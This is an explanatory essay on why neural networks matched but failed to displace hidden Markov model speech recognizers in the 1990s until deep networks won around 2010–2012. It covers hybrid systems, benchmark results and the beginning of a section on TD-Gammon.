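# Learned methods that looked ready to win decades before they did

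## What counts as a false start, and which cases qualify?

Learned methods are computer systems that get their decisive knowledge from data or experience, rather than from people who write it in. During the 1990s, several learned methods came close to the best systems in their fields, or seemed about to, but then failed to displace them for fifteen to twenty-five years. This happened to neural networks in speech recognition, machine translation, Go and chess, before they won in all four fields between about 2010 and 2020. Someone who bet on neural networks in 1995 would have been right, but roughly two decades early, so these cases matter to anyone judging a new method by its early results.

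Translation shows the difference between hand-built and learned methods. *From Feature to Paradigm* (Costa-jussà, 2018) describes a rule-based translator, which analyses the source sentence, uses hand-crafted rules to convert the analysis into a form suited to the target language, and generates the output from that. Writing the rules takes experts a great deal of time. A statistical translator starts from a large collection of sentences paired with their translations. It counts which words and phrases occur together, builds a scored bilingual dictionary from the counts, and uses more text in the target language to estimate which candidate output reads most fluently. People still choose the form of the model and the data, so the distinction is one of degree.

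### Neural networks and backpropagation

A neural network is a learned method made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. In the version that Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, set out, unit j computes

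x_j = b_j + Σ_i y_i w_ij, and then y_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_j)),

where the y_i are the outputs of the layer below, the w_ij are the weights and b_j is a constant, the unit's bias. The curve squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1. Some bend of this kind is essential, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum, and extra layers would then add nothing.

The bottom layer holds the input, such as numbers describing a short slice of sound or the stones on a Go board. The top layer gives the answer. The units between them are called hidden because the training examples specify the input and the correct output but not what these units should respond to. Perceptrons, an older kind of network, also had feature detectors between input and output, but people set those detectors by hand.

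*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) gave the classic account of how to train hidden units. Training starts from small random weights. The program feeds in an example, computes the outputs layer by layer, and measures the error as E = ½ Σ (y − d)², where y is an output, d is the desired output, and the sum runs over all output units and examples. It then works backwards from the top layer, using the chain rule to find how fast the error would change with each weight. Finally, it changes each weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the error, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, and repeats the cycle.

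In one of their demonstrations, a network received a row of six on-or-off inputs and had to report whether the row was symmetrical about its centre. No single input gives any evidence about that, so a network without a middle layer cannot do the task. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, a network with two hidden units in a middle layer had learned to give mirror-image positions weights of equal size and opposite sign, so that every symmetrical row summed to zero and every other row did not. Backpropagation found this feature without the researchers supplying it, and this ability to construct features was the main reason to hope that networks could replace expert design elsewhere.

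### Incumbents and crossovers

The incumbent is the method that holds the best results in a field when a challenger appears. In speech recognition in the 1990s, the incumbent already learned from data rather than being built by hand. It was the hidden Markov model (HMM), a statistical model that treats speech as a sequence of unseen states, each producing short slices of sound. To score how well a slice fits a state, most recognizers used a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a weighted sum of bell curves. Bourlard and Morgan's *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition* describes one common way to train such a system. The program fits its scores to labelled speech, uses the fitted model to work out which stretch of each recording belongs to which state, and fits again, until the result settles. Neural networks entered the field as an alternative to one part of this system. A hybrid recognizer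 kept the HMM but scored the slices with a network instead of Gaussian mixtures.

In 1997, when the first neural translators considered here appeared, rule-based systems still did most commercial translation and the statistical approach was mainly a research programme. Statistical systems then overtook the rule-based ones. *The Ecological Footprint of Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2022) recounts that they gave better overall quality on the kinds of text they had trained on, provided there was enough of it. The neural translators that eventually won therefore beat another learned method as well as hand-written rules. In Go and chess, the early challengers faced something closer to the popular picture of a hand-written rival. The programs they faced combined tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, with a mostly hand-written evaluation function, which scores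 a position without playing it out.

Where the incumbent method also learns, extra data and faster computers help both sides, so a challenger has to improve faster than the incumbent does. Hinton and colleagues report an example from Switchboard, a standard collection of recorded telephone conversations. A recognizer based on Gaussian mixture models (GMMs) and trained on 309 hours of speech had a word error rate of 27.4% on one test set. (The word error rate is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number actually spoken.) Another GMM recognizer, with 2,000 hours of training speech, adaptation to individual speakers and several passes over each recording, had a rate of 18.6%.

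A crossover is the point at which the challenger beats the incumbent on the field's main test and practitioners switch to it. Both conditions are required, and they can be met years apart. In speech recognition, deep networks first did well on a small benchmark in 2009. Maas, Qi and colleagues date their success on large vocabularies to 2011 in *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014). Within two years of that success, the recognizers of Microsoft, Google and IBM showed gains from using deep networks.

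For translation, the sources disagree slightly. Costa-jussà has neural systems reaching the state of the art in 2015. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) notes that the one neural entry in the 2015 WMT shared task, the field's annual competition, lost to the phrase-based statistical systems. By 2017 most entries were neural, and most of those beat the statistical systems. 2015–2016 is a fair reading of both accounts. Games are easier to date on the first half of the definition, since a match has a winner. *Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon* explains that board games have long appealed as a testing ground because they are very complex but have clear-cut measures of performance.

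A false start is a learned method that reached or seemed close to the incumbent's level, failed to displace it for a decade or more, and had a close relative that later did. Interlingua translation, popular in the 1980s, does not qualify because it was not learned. It tried to route every language through one universal representation, which people had to work out by hand, and it fell into disuse because that was so hard and expensive. Because the definition requires later success, it also excludes a learned method that showed promise in 1995 and never came back, so a forecaster cannot use a list of false starts to estimate how often stalled methods recover.

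### Is a deep network the same method as a shallow one?

The phrase "close relative" makes that definition awkward to apply. The speech networks of the early 1990s typically had one layer of hidden units, while those of 2012 had four to eight. If the later networks were a new invention, then the old method lost and a different one won, and there was no false start to explain.

A workable rule is to count two systems as the same method when they use the same kind of model in the same role and train it by the same principle, even if they differ in size, depth, data or hardware. Those differences might explain the delay, and counting each one as a change of method would settle the question before anyone had looked at the evidence.

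Speech passes this test well. The network played the same role in the old and new systems, down to the arithmetic. A network trained to recognize states estimates the probability of a state given the sound, but the HMM requires a measure of how well the sound fits the state. Bourlard and Morgan therefore divided the network's output by how often the state occurs, P(state | sound) / P(state), and Hinton and colleagues did the same in 2012. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition and Related Applications*, attribute the success of the new systems largely to ordinary backpropagation in rather standard networks. The first deep speech networks also used a new method called pretraining, which sets the initial weights one layer at a time without labels, but later work found it unnecessary where labelled speech was plentiful, provided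 the random starting weights had a sensible scale. Maas and colleagues conclude that the modern systems are "quite similar" to the old hybrids.

There is a serious counterargument based on depth. Hinton and colleagues give Switchboard results for networks of nearly equal size, about 45 million weights. On a second test set, the GMM recognizer had an error rate of 23.6%. A very wide network with one hidden layer had 26.0%, or 22.4% when it was also given the neighbouring slices of sound. A network with seven hidden layers had 17.1%. Most of the winning margin therefore came from depth, which the typical network of 1992 lacked. Even the one-layer network was modern in scale, since Maas and colleagues put today's speech networks at 10 to 100 times the size of those in the original hybrid experiments.

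Still, the method allowed for depth from the start, since Rumelhart and colleagues wrote their 1986 procedure for any number of intermediate layers. According to Hinton and colleagues, researchers in the 1990s lacked adequate hardware and a reliable way to train many layers on large amounts of data. More careful starting weights later solved part of the training problem. This looks more like one method maturing than two separate methods. A reader who counts deep networks as a separate method can reasonably disagree, and would take from the speech case a lesson about waiting for an idea, whereas the rule used here suggests a lesson about waiting for scale and know-how.

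The other two cases fit less well. They count as false starts because the early methods are related to the ones that later succeeded, but real inventions came in between. The neural translators of 1997 and 2015 were both networks that took in a sentence in one language and produced it in another. In the years between, researchers developed attention, a mechanism that lets the network consult different parts of the source sentence as it writes each word. The first modern systems, which lacked attention, had shown promise only on short sentences. In Go, the winning program of 2016 included a clear descendant of the 1994 network that scored positions, but it also had another network to propose moves and a search technique that did not exist in 1994.

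The condition about roles also excludes networks used as components of the incumbent systems, where they were useful long before the crossovers. In speech, they supplied extra input features to GMM recognizers. In translation, researchers built them into statistical systems from 2006, and *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) describes their role until then as largely providing one feature among others or re-ranking candidates from an existing system. Some of these additions beat the best results of their day, but they were improvements to the incumbent. Counting them as crossovers would shorten the gap in translation by several years.

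### The cases and their dates

| Case | Years of promise | Years of crossover | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | early to mid-1990s | about 2010–2012 | 15–20 years |
| Go | 1994 | 2016 | 22 years |
| Machine translation | 1997 | 2015–2016 | 18–19 years |
| Chess | mid-1990s | 2017–2020 | 22–25 years |
| Backgammon (for contrast) | about 1990 | 1992 | almost none |

The Go crossover is the victory of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the champion Lee Sedol. The chess crossover has a range of dates because its two halves happened in different years. DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program, in 2017, and Stockfish's developers adopted a neural evaluation function in 2020.

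The table includes backgammon as a comparison, because learned methods succeeded there without a false start. Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a network, TD-Gammon, mainly by having it play against itself. By 1992 it was competitive with strong human players, and the leading backgammon programs since then have also used networks. TD-Gammon had one layer of hidden units and ran on the computers of its day. Such networks could therefore master at least one serious game, so a general inability to do so cannot be what held networks back in Go and chess.

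The four false starts were not equally promising, and speech has by far the strongest claim. Bourlard and Morgan report that in a number of controlled tests simple hybrids were at least as accurate as comparable HMM recognizers. *Large vocabulary continuous speech recognition using a hybrid connectionist-HMM system* (Hochberg, Renals and colleagues, 1994) records that ABBOT, a hybrid from Cambridge, entered the American research agency ARPA's benchmark tests on read newspaper text in November 1993. *Recent improvements to the Abbot large vocabulary CSR system* describes good performance with far fewer parameters than comparable HMM systems needed. The word "comparable" limits these claims, because the simple hybrids used one model per speech sound, while the strongest HMM systems used many, depending on the neighbouring sounds. It is fair to say that the hybrids were near parity with HMM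 systems. Deng and colleagues, looking back, say that the networks could not significantly outperform them.

The next cases are Go and chess, where networks had encouraging results against weak opponents. A 1994 Go network beat a commercial program set to a low level, playing on a reduced board. A 1995 chess network won a minority of its games against a freely available program. Both networks had clearly learned something about their game, but they were far from the level of the best programs and even further from that of the best human players.

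Translation had the least early evidence. *Recursive hetero-associative memories for translation* (Forcada and Ñeco, 1997) and *A connectionist approach to machine translation* (Castano and Casacuberta, 1997) proposed networks that would translate directly, without a statistical system around them. Castano and Casacuberta trained theirs on what they called a simple "pseudo-natural" task and reported success. This was evidence that the design worked, but it didn't measure how much improvement was needed to translate a newspaper, so a forecaster in 1997 had no score on real text from which to extrapolate.

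## Why did neural networks match the best speech recognizers in the 1990s and not replace them?

Unlike the builders of neural translators, speech researchers in the 1990s had shared tests on real recordings, with published scores. Almost every year ARPA (DARPA before 1993 and again from 1996) gave laboratories the same training recordings, then had them transcribe the same new speech. Cambridge's hybrid system, ABBOT, took part from November 1993, so we can trace fairly closely where a network kept up with the HMM systems and where it fell behind.

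### How an HMM recognizer works

An HMM recognizer looks for the word sequence W that makes

p(X | W) · P(W)

as large as possible. X is the recording, p(X | W) measures how well the words account for the sound, and P(W) is the probability that someone would say those words at all. The product comes from Bayes' rule, leaving out the probability of the recording itself, which is the same for every candidate sentence.

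The program first cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, often one every 10 milliseconds, and reduces each slice to a few dozen numbers that describe its spectrum and how fast it is changing. A pronunciation dictionary breaks every word into phones, the basic sounds of the language. Each phone is represented by a short chain of states, usually three, roughly for its beginning, middle and end. From one slice to the next, the speaker either stays in a state or moves on, and the model has a probability a_ij for each move from state i to state j. Because the speaker can stay in a state for more or fewer slices, the same chain can represent a vowel that lasts 50 milliseconds in one sentence and 150 in another.

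Every state q also needs a score p(x | q) for how well a slice x fits it. The Gaussian mixture version is

p(x | q) = Σ_m c_m N(x; μ_m, Σ_m),

where each N is a bell curve over all the numbers in the slice, with its own centre μ_m and spread Σ_m, and the weights c_m add up to 1. P(W) comes from a language model. In those years this was usually a trigram model, which estimates the probability of each word from the two words before it.

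The Viterbi algorithm puts the pieces together. Let V_t(j) be the score of the best path that ends in state j at slice t. Then

V_t(j) = p(x_t | j) · max_i [ V_{t−1}(i) · a_ij ].

For each state, the program finds the path there with the best score, multiplies that score by how well the current slice fits the state, and stores the state the path came from. When a path passes from one word to the next, the program also multiplies by the language model's probability. At the end of the sentence, it takes the path with the best final score and traces the stored states back to recover the words.

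Bourlard and Morgan admit that natural speech does not consist of steady segments with sudden jumps between them. The assumption that it does survived because it makes training and search manageable, and the best systems compensated for one of its important flaws. The k in "key" differs from the k in "coo" because the mouth is already preparing for the vowel, so these systems used separate states for the same phone when its neighbours differed. A triphone is a phone together with its left and right neighbours. There are tens of thousands of possible triphones, most of them rare, so a decision tree pools the states that sound alike. Rottland, Neukirchen and Willett, in *Performance of Hybrid MMI-Connectionist / HMM Systems on the WSJ Speech Database*, started from 21,259 triphone models with over 60,000 states and pooled the states into about 6,500.

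### What the network put in place of the Gaussian mixtures

Bourlard and Morgan's hybrid keeps all of this except p(x | q). Their network takes in a slice, usually with four more slices on either side, and in the simplest systems has one output per phone. Suppose a sound pattern occurs 100 times in the training recordings, 70 times as s and 30 times as z. The output y for s that minimizes the squared error 70(1 − y)² + 30y² is 0.7, the share of cases that were s. A large enough network with enough training therefore learns to estimate P(q | x), the probability of the state given the sound.

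The HMM needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(q | x) = p(x | q) P(q) / p(x), and so p(x | q) / p(x) = P(q | x) / P(q).

Both terms on the right of the second equation are easy to get. P(q | x) is the network's output, and P(q) is the fraction of labelled training slices that belong to the state. The left side, called a scaled likelihood, is the score the HMM needs divided by p(x). Since p(x) does not depend on the state, using scaled likelihoods divides the score of every path through the recording by the same factor, p(x_1) · p(x_2) · … · p(x_T), and the ranking of the paths stays the same.

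An example with invented numbers shows why the division matters. In British English, "lesser" and "leisure" differ only in the middle consonant. Suppose that only one slice distinguishes them, and that the network's output for it is 0.40 for s and 0.10 for zh, the consonant in "leisure". In the training recordings, s takes up 6% of the slices and zh only 0.5%, so the scaled likelihoods are 0.40 / 0.06 ≈ 6.7 for s and 0.10 / 0.005 = 20 for zh. These compare each output with how common the phone usually is, and they favour "leisure" by three to one. If the language model makes "lesser" six times as probable at that point in the sentence, "lesser" wins by two to one. Without the division it would win by 24 to one, because the rarity of zh would count in both the network's output and the language model.

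An existing recognizer supplies the first labels. Training then alternates between fitting the model and relabelling the speech, as with an ordinary HMM, until scores on held-out speech stop improving.

Bourlard and Morgan had several reasons to expect better results from a neural network than from Gaussian mixtures. A network that takes nine slices of speech as input can learn how neighbouring slices are related, whereas the standard HMM treats them as independent once the state is known. The network's training is also discriminative, meaning that each example pushes the correct output up and the wrong ones down, while ordinary Gaussian training fits each state separately to its own slices. The network also needs fewer parameters because all its outputs share the same hidden units.

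### The evidence of promise

The cleanest test of the idea changed only the recognizer's scoring component. Cohen, Rumelhart and colleagues did this in about 1992, in *Combining Neural Networks and Hidden Markov Models for Continuous Speech Recognition*, using DECIPHER, the HMM recognizer of the Californian research institute SRI. They worked with the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley, where Morgan was based. The task was Resource Management, a collection of read sentences with a 998-word vocabulary, and both kinds of system trained on the same 3,990 sentences. The simplest network had 234 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 69 outputs, one per phone. The table gives percentage word error rates on three test sets, with and without a grammar that limits which words may follow each other.

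| System | Parameters | With grammar | Without grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, one output per phone | 0.3 million | 5.8, 10.9, 9.5 | 24.7, 31.5, 30.9 |
| Network, context-dependent | 1.4 million | 4.7, 7.6, 6.6 | 18.4, 27.1, 24.9 |
| Gaussian HMM, context-dependent | 5.5 million | 3.8, 10.1, 7.0 | 19.3, 29.2, 26.6 |
| Gaussian HMM mixed with a simple network | 6.1 million | 3.2, 7.7, 5.7 | 15.9, 25.4, 21.5 |

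The context-dependent network beat the HMM in five of the six tests, with about a quarter of the parameters and a much coarser description of context. On this evidence the network was the better component, though mostly by small margins. The result in the last row of the table probably influenced practice more. Averaging the two kinds of score beat the HMM in every test, which gave an HMM laboratory a reason to add a network to its Gaussians rather than replace them. The hybrids also needed much more computation, both in training and in use.

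In one experiment in the study, Cohen and colleagues tried to copy the HMM's three-state phones by giving the network 200 outputs, one per state, instead of 69. The word error rate rose by almost 30%, and ICSI had a similar result. Cohen and colleagues explained that the network now had to separate nearly identical slices that differed only in which part of a phone the HMM had assigned them to. They then used separate output layers for each context and each part of the phone, all fed by one shared hidden layer, so that the network never had to tell two versions of the same phone apart. In this second stage of training, they saved a lot of time by keeping the hidden units fixed and adjusting only the weights into the output layers.

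The next step up in difficulty was the Wall Street Journal task, in which volunteers read newspaper sentences aloud. Bourlard and Morgan describe a network of over a million weights, trained on millions of slices and tested with a 5,000-word vocabulary. It made clearly fewer errors than a smaller network, and they concluded that the extra parameters had helped greatly. On the same task, Rottland and colleagues instead used networks to sort slices into classes, which an otherwise ordinary HMM then used as input. This gave an error rate of 10.5%, compared with 13.4% for the standard sorting method, and better triphones and a trigram language model lowered it to 6.6%. They acknowledged that the best Gaussian systems were still more accurate. They expected further improvements to close the gap, but these would have made training impractically slow on their workstations.

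ABBOT was the most thoroughly tested of the hybrids. Its network was recurrent, meaning that part of its output at one slice became part of its input at the next, so earlier sounds in the sentence could influence the current decision. The output lagged four slices behind the input so that the network could also use some of the sound that followed. Hochberg and colleagues improved the system after its first ARPA test by modelling how long phones last and combining several networks.

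*The 1995 ABBOT LVCSR System for Multiple Unknown Microphones*, by Kershaw, Robinson and Renals, describes a recognizer with a 60,000-word vocabulary, used for the November 1995 test. ABBOT's official error rate was 12.5% with a good close-talking microphone and 19.8% with a mixture of microphones that the laboratories did not know in advance. The basic system had 54 outputs, one per phone. Small additional networks expanded these to 527 context-dependent phones and cut errors by 11% to 15%, depending on the test. The acoustic networks were trained on the smaller of the two standard sets of Wall Street Journal recordings, with 84 speakers rather than 284.

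The hybrids got their best result in SQALE, a European project that compared recognizers across languages under common rules. Steeneken and van Leeuwen (1995) published the first official scores for its four systems in *Multi-lingual assessment of speaker independent large vocabulary speech-recognition systems*. Error rates under the strict conditions ranged from 13% to 20%, according to the European Commission's project summary, CORDIS's *Speech Recognizer Quality Assessement for Linguistic Engineering*. Bourlard and Morgan report that ABBOT, a hybrid, did slightly better than any other leading European system and needed about a tenth of the computing time. Its acoustic models had a few hundred thousand parameters, while competing models had millions.

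SQALE's rules probably suited a network. *Connectionist Acoustic Modelling in the ABBOT System* (Cook, Robinson and Christie, 1998) describes the British English part: 13.4 hours of training speech from 92 people, a fixed 20,000-word vocabulary, and prescribed dictionaries and language models. With so little speech, a system with thousands of context-dependent states has few examples of each, and the shortage hurts a compact network with shared parameters less. By 1998 the Cambridge group had reduced ABBOT's error rate on the same test sentences to 13.8%, using 465 context-dependent phones and networks that worked from two different descriptions of the sound. About 2.5% of the spoken words were outside the vocabulary, so no system could have achieved an error rate near zero.

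### Where the HMM systems pulled ahead

Bourlard and Morgan conceded that the best pure HMM systems beat the best hybrids on some tasks with a large amount of training data, though the margin was often small and the HMM systems were much more complex. The gap became hard to overlook when ARPA's tests moved to television and radio news, where studio speech alternates with telephone calls, background music and people talking over noise.

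For the 1996 test, the laboratories had about 35 hours of transcribed broadcasts to train on. Cook, Kershaw and colleagues report in *Transcription of Broadcast Television and Radio News* that their system, ABBOT, had an error rate of 54.6% on the practice recordings when it used the previous year's newspaper models. Training on broadcasts and merging two networks lowered this to 42.7%, and adding context-dependent phones lowered it to 37.5%. The conventional recognizer built by the American firm BBN had an error rate of 29.4% on the same recordings. On the final test, ABBOT's official error rate was 34.7%, ranging from 25.8% on studio speech to 53.1% on segments that combined several difficulties. Some of the shortfall arose because the training data reached Cambridge late, leaving time for only one round of labelling, and because the group did not adapt its models to the speakers in the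 test.

The following year offers a better comparison, because Cambridge University's engineering department entered both ABBOT and a Gaussian HMM recognizer called HTK. *BN Recognition Systems*, a slide comparing the 1997 entries, gives error rates of 15.9% for HTK, 20.4% for BBN and 27.2% for ABBOT. ABBOT made about 70% more errors than the HMM system from the same department, only about two years after SQALE. Still, HTK and BBN, both conventional systems, were 4.5 points apart, so a good part of the differences must have come from something other than the choice between Gaussians and a network.

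The slide also lists design choices that help to explain the ranking. HTK's states depended on two phones on either side, even across word boundaries, while ABBOT's depended only on the immediate neighbours within the word. HTK also had separate models for men and women, which ABBOT lacked, and went through five rounds of speaker adaptation. All of these used more data and computing to make the models more detailed, and they were easy to implement in a Gaussian system. With twice as much speech, the decision tree could split the pooled states further and give each new state its own bell curves. Training was also easy to divide between computers, because each could process a share of the recordings and add its totals to the rest. Backpropagation in small steps is much harder to divide, because each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

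Recognizers that used Gaussians (bell curves) were also easier to adapt to a new speaker. From a few of the speaker's sentences, the program could estimate how to shift and stretch the centres of thousands of these curves at once, with different adjustments for different classes of sound. ABBOT, which used a neural network, had a small extra layer that transformed the input before it reached the main network. In 1995 this layer cut errors on unknown microphones by 18%, so networks could adapt to speakers too, but only the input changed and the main network stayed fixed.

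Somewhat later, discriminative training removed the hybrids' other advantage. It adjusts the Gaussians so that the correct sentence scores better than competing sentences, instead of fitting each state separately. An early form brought no gain in HTK's 1998 system, so it cannot account for the gap in the news tests. In the following years, Cambridge researchers made it work on large collections of telephone speech, and other laboratories adopted it. Gaussian systems could then do most of what Bourlard and Morgan had listed as reasons to prefer a network.

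Robinson, Cook and colleagues, among others, had worried that networks with one output per phone could not make much use of large training sets. Their *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* (2000) tested whether the networks failed to benefit from more data or their builders had lacked the computers to find out. They trained sixteen networks, combining four hidden-layer sizes (500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units) with four amounts of data (an eighth, a quarter, half and all of 74 hours of broadcasts). Errors kept falling over the whole range as long as network and data grew together. They also trained a network of 8,000 hidden units on 142 hours. Combined with the recurrent network, it had an error rate of 25.4% on part of the 1997 test, compared with 27.2% for the combination that used 4,000 units. Part of that gain came from better labels. Training the larger network took 21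 days on special-purpose hardware.

This seems to me the most informative result of the decade for anyone judging the method, even though the score itself was poor.

Training a larger network on more speech still reduced errors, and nobody had found the point at which the gains stopped. But each further doubling of both the network and the data would have made training take about four times as long, on machines that already needed three weeks. By the time the paper appeared, five of its six authors had left the groups where they did the work.

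Networks stayed in use in a subordinate role. Hermansky, Ellis and Sharma (2000), in *Tandem Connectionist Feature Extraction for Conventional HMM Systems*, trained a network to recognize phones as before, but then passed its outputs to an ordinary Gaussian system as a new description of the sound. This cut the error rate on spoken digits in noise by 35% or more. A laboratory could keep its triphones and adaptation methods and still benefit from a network's ability to tell phones apart. This improved the Gaussian systems and made replacing them completely look less necessary.

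### The argument about error rates

Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan had by then offered another explanation for the stall. Their 1996 article in *Speech Communication*, *Towards Increasing Speech Recognition Error Rates*, compared the field to a training program stuck in a local minimum. Such a program changes its settings in small steps and only when the change lowers the error. It can get stuck at settings that no small change improves, even though very different settings would give a much lower error.

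Applied to research, the argument is that replacing one part of an HMM recognizer usually raises the error rate at first, even if the new part is better in principle, because laboratories had spent years tuning the existing parts to work together. If editors and funders reward only lower error rates, researchers will drop the new idea before anyone has tuned the rest of the system to it, and only small changes to the existing design will survive. The three proposed that researchers should sometimes accept a higher error rate for the sake of a sounder method or a better understanding of speech.

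The journal also published replies, including *Five Speculations (and a Divertimento) on the Themes of H. Bourlard, H. Hermansky and N. Morgan* by Frederick Jelinek, who had led the IBM group that made statistical recognition the standard approach. His group's history is a good reason to keep judging recognizers by their error rates. Statistical recognizers displaced systems built on expert knowledge of phonetics largely because they did better in measured comparisons. Without those comparisons, the argument between the two schools might have gone on indefinitely. Most ideas that raise the error rate are simply worse, so a rule that tolerates higher error needs some way to identify the promising ones, which a metaphor about valleys does not provide.

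The failed experiment with 200 outputs supports Bourlard and his co-authors. Giving a network one output per HMM state raised the error rate in 1992, so its developers sensibly dropped the design, but a version of it was part of the system that won in 2011. However, American and European agencies funded work on the hybrids through most of the decade, and ABBOT kept entering official tests without having to win. More patience also would not have shortened a 21-day training run. The incentives may well have delayed the field by some years after 2000, when few groups were scaling up networks, but the shortage of computing is the more convincing explanation for the 1990s.

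### The crossover of 2009–2012

The revival began with a small test that Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, presented in 2009 in *Deep Belief Networks for Phone Recognition*. They tested their system on TIMIT, a collection of read sentences on which researchers count wrong phones rather than wrong words. The system was a hybrid of the old kind, with one output for each of the three states of each of 61 phones, but its network had several hidden layers.

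Hinton and colleagues' 2012 paper, by researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, compares these results with older ones. A recurrent network from the early 1990s had a phone error rate of 26.1%, slightly better than a standard context-dependent HMM at 27.3%. By the time of the revival, discriminative training had brought Gaussian triphone systems to 21.7%. A Toronto network with eight hidden layers reached 20.7%. Its input was a fairly direct description of the spectrum instead of the more processed numbers that suit Gaussians. A one-point lead on a small benchmark was hardly enough by itself to make a company rebuild its recognizer.

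Dahl then worked with Yu, Deng and Acero at Microsoft on spoken search queries. They replaced the phone-state outputs with context-dependent ones, using pooled triphone states taken directly from a Gaussian system. With 24 hours of training speech, the share of queries containing at least one error fell from 36.2% to 30.4%.

Seide, Li and Yu, also at Microsoft, produced the result that persuaded the field. Their *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011) applied the same design to Switchboard telephone conversations, with 309 hours of training speech and 9,304 outputs. The error rate on one test set fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. That roughly matched the Gaussian recognizer mentioned earlier that was trained on 2,000 hours of speech, and the deep network did so in a single pass without adapting to individual speakers.

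The four-laboratory paper showed that more than one group achieved the gain, and on more than one kind of speech. The figures below are word error rates in per cent, except for Bing, where they are the percentage of queries with an error.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Gaussian HMM | Deep hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, first test set | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 |
| Switchboard, second test set | 309 | 23.6 | 16.1 |
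| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0 (with more training speech) | 12.3 |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 |

The smallest relative gain, about 7%, was on broadcast news, where ABBOT had fallen behind. Laboratories had been refining Gaussian systems for that task for fifteen years, and the training set was a modest 50 hours. If the researchers had tested only on broadcast news, the new networks might have looked like another small improvement.

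### Which changes mattered

Seide and his colleagues varied the number of hidden layers but kept 2,048 units in each. On the second Switchboard test set, the Gaussian system had a word error rate of 23.6%, and the networks had the following rates.

| Hidden layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate (%) | 24.2 | 20.4 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 17.2 | 17.1 |

Even a network with a single hidden layer of about 16,000 units had a word error rate of 22.1%, worse than one with two layers of ordinary width. The first four layers gave most of the benefit of depth, and the last two added almost nothing.

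The left end of the table matters as much as the right. A network with one hidden layer, the typical design of 1992, came within a point of a discriminatively trained Gaussian system once it had thousands of context-dependent outputs and 309 hours of speech, and a very wide one did slightly better than the Gaussians. So modern data and outputs brought the old design back to roughly the parity it had enjoyed in the early 1990s, and depth turned parity into a clear win. (Experiments that rerun old networks in other fields come up later.)

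Early hybrids worked better with few outputs. In 1992, 200 outputs did worse than 69, and Robinson and colleagues still held in 2000 that networks did best with few states. But in 2011, a single output layer with 9,304 context-dependent states worked very well. Cohen and colleagues' early network more likely failed because it had too few examples, since 3,990 short sentences amount to only a few hours of speech. They had blamed the nature of discriminative training, but the later networks were trained discriminatively too. The new hybrids also depended on the method they replaced, because a Gaussian system supplied both the pooled states and the first labels for every slice.

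None of this would have been practical without graphics processors, which were designed for computer games and carry out thousands of simple operations at once. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained large networks up to 70 times as fast on such a chip as on an ordinary dual-core processor. A speech group no longer had to design its own hardware, as Berkeley had done in the 1990s. Training was still difficult to divide between many machines, and in 2012 Hinton and colleagues called this the biggest disadvantage of deep networks compared with Gaussian mixtures.

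Pretraining, in which each new layer learns to model the activity of the layer below before any labels are used, received much of the credit at first and appeared in the titles of the early papers. On TIMIT, which has only a few hours of speech, it lowered a six-layer network's phone error rate from 23.4% to 22.4%. On Switchboard, the Microsoft group measured error rates of 17.1% with pretraining and 17.4% without it for a seven-layer network, a small difference compared with the seven-point gap between the deep network and a shallow one. Pretraining's main contribution may have been to convince people around 2009 that deep networks could be trained at all. They then found simpler ways to train them.

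Most leading recognizers in 2025–2026 are single large networks that turn sound directly into text, without an HMM. They are trained on up to millions of hours of speech, and a large language model often produces the words.

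## Why did TD-Gammon learn backgammon so well?

TD-Gammon made its own training data by playing backgammon against itself, whereas speech networks could learn only from recordings that a person or an existing recognizer had labelled. By the mid-1990s, TD-Gammon was close to the level of the best human players.

In backgammon, two players move fifteen checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points, and rolls of two dice determine how far the checkers can move. The first player to take all fifteen off the far end wins. A lone checker on a point is called a blot, and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point block the opponent from landing there. A win before the opponent has taken off any checkers is called a gammon and counts double.

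Backgammon's dice make deep tree search impractical. There are 21 possible rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions by several hundred, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. Backgammon programs therefore depended on their evaluation functions, which programmers had found very hard to write well. The strongest hand-written program, Hans Berliner's BKG, dated from the 1970s.

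Gerald Tesauro had first tried to learn the evaluation function from people. In *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, Tesauro and Sejnowski trained networks on positions that a human expert had scored. Tesauro's next program, Neurogammon, learned from recorded expert games. In each position, backpropagation trained the network to score the expert's move higher than the other legal moves. Neurogammon won the backgammon tournament at the 1989 Computer Olympiad, but it played only at a strong intermediate level.

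### The network and its inputs

*Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) describes the first self-taught version in detail. The network had 198 inputs and a single layer of up to 40 hidden units. Each point on the board had four inputs for White's checkers and four for Black's. The first three stood for exactly one, two or three checkers, and the fourth gave the number beyond three. These made up 192 of the inputs, and the other six recorded the checkers waiting to re-enter after a hit, the checkers already taken off, and whose turn it was.

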